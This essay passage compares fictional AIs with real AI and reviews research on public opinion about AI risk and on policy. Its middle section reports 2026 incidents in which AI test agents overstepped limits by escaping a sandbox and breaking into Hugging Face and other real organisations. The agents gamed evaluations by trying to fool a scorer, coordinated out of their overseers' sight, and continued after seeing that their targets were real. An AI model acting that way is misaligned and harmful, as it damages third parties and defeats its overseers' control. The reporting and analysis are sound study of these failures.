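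The attack itself makes much less sense. A computer that started a nuclear war in 1997 would lose the power stations and chip factories it depended on, and the people who repaired them. It would first need robots to replace those people. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, the AIs cooperate with humans until they no longer depend on them. This is a more sensible plan, though it would be less exciting on film.

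There is no hatred in *Her*. Theodore finds out that Samantha, the operating system he loves, is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* calls this one of the least apocalyptic failures in fiction and judges that the AIs mostly change people for the better. That seems fair, but the users suddenly lose somebody they love and have no say in it. A company could cause the same loss today by withdrawing a chatbot.

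The Entity has the weakest motive of the seven. It wants to start a nuclear war and survive it in a secure vault, but neither film gives it much reason to want the war.

### Persuasion as a route to power

Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, has almost no power except conversation. She can cause power cuts, but she needs Caleb, the visiting programmer, to change the door locks. Her maker, Nathan, has made him easier to persuade by choosing a lonely young man with no family and basing Ava's face on the pornography Caleb had looked at.

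There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Today's models are considerably more capable. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker is weaker evidence, because the model had human help and the favour was small.

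Within a week, Caleb betrays his employer and puts himself in danger for what he knows is a machine, which is far more than changing an opinion or solving a puzzle. The experiment on conspiracy theories doesn't show whether an AI could get someone to do this, since nobody in it had to give anything up. People who have spent months talking to a chatbot might well do more for it than strangers in a study would. The *Mission: Impossible* films go much further. The Entity predicts individual people's actions so well that its enemies can hardly surprise it, and research on persuasion gives no reason to expect that.

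### One off switch and nobody in charge

Bowman, the last astronaut in *2001*, stops HAL by removing its memory modules one at a time, which works only because HAL is in one room. In the *Mission: Impossible* films, the Entity has spread through the world's networks, yet the heroes can defeat it because its original source code is in a sunken Russian submarine. Recovering a program's original source code doesn't normally affect the copies. *Colossus* makes the opposite assumption, that no off switch will work, but there at least the designers chose this deliberately.

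Companies are nearly absent from these stories. The firm in *Her* sells its operating system and then disappears from the story, even when its product forms thousands of romantic relationships. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan owns the world's leading search engine, but he builds Ava alone in the mountains. The shrewdest detail is in "Runaround", where the robot Speedy gets into trouble partly because its manufacturer wanted to protect an expensive product.

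Competition does appear, though it is between governments. In *Colossus*, the Americans learn just after switching on their computer that the Soviets have built one too. In the *Mission: Impossible* films, every major power wants to capture the Entity, so nobody except the heroes wants to destroy it. Both are useful pictures of a race, and either could easily be about companies instead.

Only *Ex Machina* is about a test. Nathan asks Caleb to judge whether Ava is conscious, but he really wants to see whether she can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. The test is clever, but its safety arrangements are very poor, since the only people present when she passes are her maker and the man she has deceived. No regulator appears in any of the seven stories.

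### The break-ins of July 2026

Until this summer, comparisons between these stories and real AI had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments. Then AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations during testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

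According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

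Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some invented signatures to prove who had written a message.

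The agents were trying to pass their test. Some of its tasks appear to be impossible, and many agents had concluded that theirs was. They had soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected a scoring program to read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face's computers held clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. If METR is right, the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

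OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). The gap may partly exist because agents with unsolved tasks kept working longer and had more time to find the board. But the gap strongly suggests that the tasks themselves helped cause the trouble.

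The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes them as seeking solutions. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. Interest in the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%.

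METR's figures deserve some caution. Its researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They admit that they would have struggled to tell if it had misled them, and that they did not check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without this being disclosed in the report. None of the accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anybody. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent that had broken in "wasn't trying to break things".

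The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, affecting three organisations, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been instructed to break into an imaginary company and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner.

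The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer, unreleased model realised that its target was real and stopped.

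Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports it for two of the three models. The conclusion fits Opus 4.7, which was responsible for four of the six runs, less well, because a false belief can't explain what a model does after correcting that belief. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the newer model's better behaviour, because these were three separate accidents and not a controlled comparison. A different case followed within days. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

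### Which stories came closest

"Runaround" comes closest to explaining the Hugging Face attack. Speedy and the agents both had an instruction they could not carry out as intended, and nobody had told them what to do in that case. Their rules also failed in a similar way, because something else outweighed them. For Speedy, the danger outweighed his orders. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or ethically doubtful, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

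*Ex Machina* has the most similar setting, because Ava also escapes during a test of her abilities. *Colossus* is the best match for the message board, since its two computers start talking to each other and soon develop a language their makers can't follow. But the agents' messages were in compressed English, so people could still work out most of them.

The research model in the incident developed its habits over the course of its training, when it sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for using tools it was not supposed to have. OpenAI found that the model probed off-limits systems more often as one training run went on. This does not resemble Skynet's awakening, and none of the seven stories shows an AI picking up a bad habit because somebody kept rewarding it.

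Persuasion played a much smaller part than it does in the films. The agents found passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed online, so they had little need to persuade people. A few did ask for access to private data, and one made its request from the stolen account that looked most respectable. The agents mostly persuaded each other. Some acted as recruiters. When another agent was nearly out of time, they pressured it to try experiments that would probably ruin its chances of passing.

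Several agents voluntarily accepted the end of their own runs so that the others could learn something, and one was told to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". AIs like these are hard to find in fiction, where HAL begs Bowman to stop and Ava kills to avoid being overwritten. The agents' behavior counts against the idea that every capable AI will try to preserve itself, although agents that cooperate this readily could be harder to control than a single selfish one.

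The agents also had odder scruples than a screenwriter would be likely to invent. During the operation, one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the email because it would be manipulative, and the first obeyed. One agent refused to join the attack. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

The stories' biggest omission is the ordinary organisation that sees a problem and doesn't grasp it. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found a serious break-in to its own systems and took the affected service offline. It replaced the service, wiped the messages and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had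 a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response.

The lesson about off switches here is more complicated than the one in the films. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and that would probably have worked. Wiping one message board was not enough, because the agents could build another. The attack lost most of its force on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Bowman knows in *2001* that HAL is trying to kill him, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

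None of the seven stories has an AI that, like Anthropic's models, harms real people because it thinks they are part of an exercise. But in the famous film *WarGames* (1983), which is not one of the seven, a military computer prepares to launch real missiles while playing what it treats as a game. Including *WarGames* in the table would have made fiction look better informed, so a fair verdict needs a larger and less selective sample.

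### Three hundred works and 115 machines

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and groups its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| An AI that satisfies one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
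| Power over others | The AI turning against its makers |

Control connects the two columns, since whether a robot servant is a pleasure or a threat depends on whether its owner is in charge.

The seven stories cover this range badly. Five are mainly about AI turning against people. *Her* is about desire and loneliness, and "Runaround" is about a robot that does dangerous work for people. None is mainly about living longer or losing a job to a machine. The seven therefore make fiction look more focused on rebellion than the larger survey does. But Cave and Dihal's scheme classifies hopes and fears without counting how often each occurs, so it can't show what share of stories end in an uprising.

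Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, took a more statistical approach. They worked with science fiction critics and writers to choose 115 examples of AI, rated their characteristics, and used a computer to group the ones that were alike. Wright (2022), who summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the four groups that emerged:

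- Humanlike AIs have bodies like ours, speak well and lead independent lives. They were the most common, and writers usually treat them as metaphors for people.
- Machinelike AIs follow a fixed routine and do damage because they can't adapt.
- "Buddy" AIs help a person with a task or extend what the person can do.
- Infrastructure AIs run facilities and connect many systems.

Ava and the Terminator look humanlike, while Colossus is infrastructure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and were built to carry out tasks, so they are closest to the buddies. According to Wright, the researchers thought buddies and infrastructure might become the main way of portraying AI's future. If so, the most common fictional AI is a poor guide to the kind behind the July attack.

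Osawa and colleagues chose their examples partly for variety, so the size of each group doesn't show how often audiences encounter that kind of AI. A list of the highest-earning films might contain even more humanlike machines. The study also grouped the AIs by their traits, and an AI in any of the four groups could do harm through malice or a bad instruction.

Longer lists have their own problems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) asked a language model to recall works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, then kept asking it for titles it had missed. This method is quick but probably favours famous works, because a model's training data will contain far more about *The Terminator* than about a forgotten short story.

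None of these projects seems to have counted the reasons fictional AIs do harm. Researchers could do this using the fiction among Cave and Dihal's 300 works. Two people would independently sort each harmful AI by the cause of the harm, such as hatred, self-defence, a badly specified goal or human misuse. They would have to decide in advance how to classify Skynet, which most people would put under hatred although its stated motive in the film is self-defence.

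## Whether stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms or better futures

Critics say that talk of extinction draws concern away from biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation, and that dark stories keep people from imagining a good future with AI. These claims need separate evidence, because a person could worry about bias as much as ever and still have no idea what such a future would look like.

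### The distraction claim

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes the editorial to dispute it. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed blamed the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books for making superintelligence easy to talk about, whether or not it is the greatest risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that speculative risks "divert attention to science fiction".

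*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions the several steps on which the claim depends. For example, some critics think talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from the harm AI does now. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. More investment also needn't reduce attention to present harms, since a bigger industry gives journalists and regulators more to look into.

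### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

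Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

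| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
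| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if every one were false, they could expect three or four significant results by luck (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted P-values allow for this.

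The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven rose, though only one rise was significant after adjustment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms too. The evidence for an increase is weak, because the one found in the first experiment was much less certain in the third.

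The one fall is harder to dismiss than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less, a result that only just missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the two results differ by more than would usually be expected by chance. This may be partly because only the second experiment included British participants, or because people rated more statements in the third. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

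### Concern, attention and money

Headlines are a poor substitute for novels because people read five of them in a minute or two, while a reader might spend ten hours with *Origin* and remember its AI, Winston, for years. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who finish a novel about a murderous AI care less about biased hiring software.

Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can give every danger a 9. People can worry equally about two problems and still have only enough money to address one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and to support a petition for responsible AI, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

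In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, 12.5% of them would have chosen each one (3 ÷ 24). Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Disinformation, at 22.1%, ranked just above dangerous capabilities, at 21.6%. Extinction evidently did not dominate these experts' concerns, though a five-year limit favours nearer dangers.

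The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to believe the distraction claim and now says he was wrong. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that lobby governments, and he doesn't think distraction has happened in either case. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early case in which campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe benefited from each other's work, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate. This is one informed observer's judgement, and it doesn't show how legislators or foundations would have spent their time and money if nobody had mentioned extinction.

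No direct replication seems to have appeared since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still calls the question contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since talk of catastrophe might distract government committees without distracting newspaper readers.

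### Sixty students in Budapest

The complaint that stories of catastrophe crowd out better futures rests largely on Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 students. They interviewed 30 before ChatGPT's release, between October 2021 and April 2022, and another 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old and studied subjects outside science and technology. Only 15 of them said they liked science fiction.

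The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. This was sensible, because someone can describe a robot uprising in detail and still think it absurd.

The students had little trouble describing bad futures. About a third used a film title as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. Asked for a distant negative future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. They included seven of the eight students who said it hadn't influenced them, though mentioning science fiction doesn't prove that it influenced them.

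The good futures students described were mostly about convenience, such as smart homes and robots that did the washing-up. Some students hoped for better healthcare but didn't explain how it would be better. Few could name a hopeful film, and the ones they named were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which really shows a utopia. Some based their good future on the early part of a film, before things go wrong. Others described a good future in detail, so the difficulty was common but not universal.

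Most students did not expect the films to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it altogether. Students usually thought a film exaggerated a real problem, so they expected a milder version of it or thought the dramatic version might arrive in 100 to 200 years. A few found the films so negative that they became more favourable to AI. These answers fit Kitzinger's view that audiences don't treat films as forecasts, and they show how a film can give people images of AI without determining what they expect to happen.

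Using AI changed how students talked about it. In the earlier interviews, many had used nothing more advanced than a digital assistant such as Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round of interviews, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Most no longer assumed that AI could never make art. Some thought fluent chatbots made the films seem more realistic, while others thought using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were.

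Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews lend some support to the claim that stories of catastrophe distract people from present harms, because students talked mostly about remote disasters and said little about nearer ones. But the interviewers asked for a very negative future, and that question is more likely to bring up an uprising than a faulty hiring program. Students in the second wave also talked more about present harms, even though the same films were still around. Lack of experience with AI explains why the first wave said less about these harms at least as well as distraction does.

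Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample is small and far from representative. They suspect that people of the students' age have seen more dystopias than older people, who might therefore show a smaller gap. The two waves also had different participants, which could explain some of the change between them. The researchers compared how vividly students described good and bad futures but give no count of the details in each, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

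### Fiction, or the ease of describing disaster

Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of hopeful stories, which leaves people with no plots to borrow. A simpler explanation is that disaster is easier to describe. One flood can ruin a town, but a good town needs schools, jobs, clean water and neighbours who get along, and people disagree about what it should look like. If good futures are hard to describe, that may be one reason for the shortage of hopeful films.

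Both explanations are probably partly right. Fiction is the obvious reason so many students chose the same disasters, including students who had never seen the films. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." It is less clear that fiction is why their good futures lacked detail. Students in the second wave relied less on films, yet many still found the future hard to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter's explanation is also hard to test, because even people who avoid the films know the plots.

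A study could allow for the general ease of describing disaster by also asking the same people about a subject that films rarely cover, such as their town's water supply in fifty years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give 12 concrete details of a bad future with AI and 4 of a good one, but 9 and 5 for the water supply. The gap is 8 details for AI and 4 for water, so about half of the AI gap would come from the general ease of describing disaster. The other half would come from something particular to AI, which could be films or the news.

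An experiment could separate the effect of films from that of news by giving some people a hopeful story about AI and others an equally long story about something else. A few weeks later, both groups would describe the best future they could imagine. If readers of the hopeful story described good futures unlike the one in it, they would have gained more than a plot to copy, and Vicsek and Pinter's explanation would look much stronger. A comparison with Japan, where popular robots such as Astro Boy are often heroes, would also help, although Japan differs from Hungary in many other ways.

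Vicsek and Pinter argue that people need a picture of a good future before they can work towards one, but they do not test this. Campaigners got lead out of petrol because it was poisoning children, without needing stories about a better future. AI may be different, because it could change so much of life at once that most choices would remain even after people had avoided the known harms. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps towards it, and they also mention the contests for hopeful stories. They warn that neither will help much if the results stay in expert workshops, or if wealthy people in rich countries decide what counts as desirable.

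### Whether fear of extinction leads to action

People can also picture a catastrophe, believe in it and do nothing. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a May and June poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

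By those figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27). Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% made AI a priority (4 ÷ 73). Allowing for rounding, voters who believed that AI will probably kill everyone were about as likely as other voters to treat it as a leading issue. This is discouraging for campaigners who warn of extinction. It also counts against the distraction claim, because a belief that people give so little priority can hardly be crowding out their other concerns.

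In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. They think people avoid reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. They add that people engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and that films help audiences picture a loss of control but can make it seem to belong with superhero villains. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms work this way for AI.

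In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Making people choose stops them from rating everything highly, but it shows only which messages they prefer, so someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have had to mark some as the least compelling.

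The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In the team's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a badly worded message about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

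Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of catastrophe seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their finding therefore goes against their own instincts, which makes it somewhat more credible. But they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and people who run or plan campaigns have an interest in showing that better messages can build a movement. Their strategy nearly reverses the claim that catastrophe distracts from present harms, because they hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also guard against catastrophe. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

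Other evidence suggests that warnings about jobs do not reliably lead to action. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, began with a similar puzzle, which is that people widely expect AI to transform the labour market, yet AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue.

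Warnings of extinction can at least change estimates of the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The survey also had no questions about present harms or plans to act, so it can't settle whether such warnings distract people from present harms or mobilise them.

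A real incident may persuade people better than a warning or a film. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made catastrophe fairly plausible to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and participants then began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*.

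Engagious, a message-testing firm, gives no figures for the effect and doesn't say who paid for the work. Between the rounds it also rewrote other parts of the script and added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That admission probably prompted some of the film titles. The most useful finding for campaigners is that first-round participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

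## What stories have done to officials and AI developers

Surveys can't measure a story's effect on one president or one head of an AI company, so the evidence has to come from particular decisions. There are many anecdotes, usually about an official who watched a film and later signed a policy. These are stronger evidence if someone recorded them at the time and if the official wasn't already going to sign.

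### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June, and Ronald Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). Four days later, Reagan was at the White House with cabinet members and congressmen. In MEL Magazine's retelling, nobody else there had seen the film, so he put down his index cards and described the plot at length while the defence experts tried not to smirk.

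Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that called for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's communications and computers. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes it as the first White House policy directive on hacking.

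New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington. It is better than most, but New America, MEL Magazine and Cold War Daily all rely on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so their agreement adds little to his account. Kaplan drew on interviews, and his book came out 33 years after the meeting. There is also some evidence from the time. In 1984 a House of Representatives committee, reporting on a computer crime bill, cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines.

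Reagan's officials had earlier work to build on. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about network security since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. The Pentagon had also set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. One of the worried scientists, Willis Ware, had helped with the film. When its writers wondered whether the military really left its computers open to ordinary phone lines, he told them that it did, so that officers could work from home at weekends. Through the film, a warning that specialists had been giving for years reached Reagan, who asked his top general about it within a week.

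Other events in the fifteen months between *WarGames* and the directive may also have contributed to it. In the summer of 1983, for instance, the FBI tracked down a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The directive also gave the NSA a leading role in protecting civilian agencies' computers, an arrangement that Congress largely undid in 1987. That idea did not come from the film. *WarGames* probably made the government act sooner, but it seems to have had little influence on what the government decided.

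Reagan's response to *WarGames* also isn't much of a precedent for AI. The computer in the film can't tell a game from a war, but Reagan's question led to a policy on computer break-ins rather than on that problem.

### Biden and the Entity

A similar anecdote, with much less evidence behind it, concerns President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine, one weekend at Camp David. Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

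Reed assumed that Biden was already concerned, and the dates support this. The film came out in July 2023, but Biden had met civil society groups in San Francisco in June to discuss AI and told them to take as long as they needed. On 21 July, about ten days after the film's release, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which announced at the same time that it was working on an executive order. Unless Biden saw an advance copy, he could have got the idea from the film only in those few days. Boak and O'Brien also describe two cabinet discussions, two meetings of his science advisers and a final review that lasted 70 minutes instead of 30.

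The accounts trace Biden's decision to prioritise labelling AI-generated material to fakes he had seen and heard, rather than to the film. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of someone's voice into a whole fake conversation. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. That would be useful if an AI like the film's Entity existed, but the requirement built on what the companies had already promised.

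Some later reports exaggerated the film's influence. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, and the website of the radio station WFMK said the film had partially inspired it. The entertainment site Popverse was more careful, suggesting a slight influence at most. It pointed out that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film. Reed's words support only the claim that the film gave Biden more to worry about. There is no sign that it changed the decision to issue the order or the timing.

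### Vance and *AI 2027*

JD Vance, the American vice president, is probably the most senior politician to say he has read *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario for the *New York Times* in May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and asked early on when Skynet would be fully operational. Later that month, Vance told Douthat in another interview that he had read Kokotajlo's work.

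In one way this is better evidence than the Biden anecdote, because Vance said it himself, less than two months after the scenario came out. But there is no decision to connect it with. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might continue while America paused.

Some readers who worry about AI took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed, since Vance seemed to see a pause mainly as a way of losing to China. Others thought it remarkable that one piece of writing had got a vice president to discuss a pause. Both groups may overestimate the influence of *AI 2027*. The US government had treated China as its main rival for more than a decade, and in Paris that February, Vance had already said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration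 published an AI plan whose title began with "Winning the Race".

The scenario may even have strengthened Vance's worry. In the story, the Americans see stopping as dangerous because their Chinese rival is so close behind. A reader who already feared China could finish *AI 2027* fearing it more, which is not the influence that supporters of a pause hoped for. To find out, a historian would need to compare what Vance and his staff wrote about pausing before and after he read it.

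### The campaigners who avoided the Terminator

Charli Carpenter, whose survey with Kevin Young found that reminding the public about killer-robot films had little effect, also studied the people campaigning to ban killer robots. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. This method is better than collecting anecdotes because she could compare what campaigners told her with what they did in front of diplomats.

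In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Carpenter had already described some of what she saw. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons with experts at the United Nations in Geneva. No campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. According to Carpenter, the speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter took this as a dig at the campaigners.

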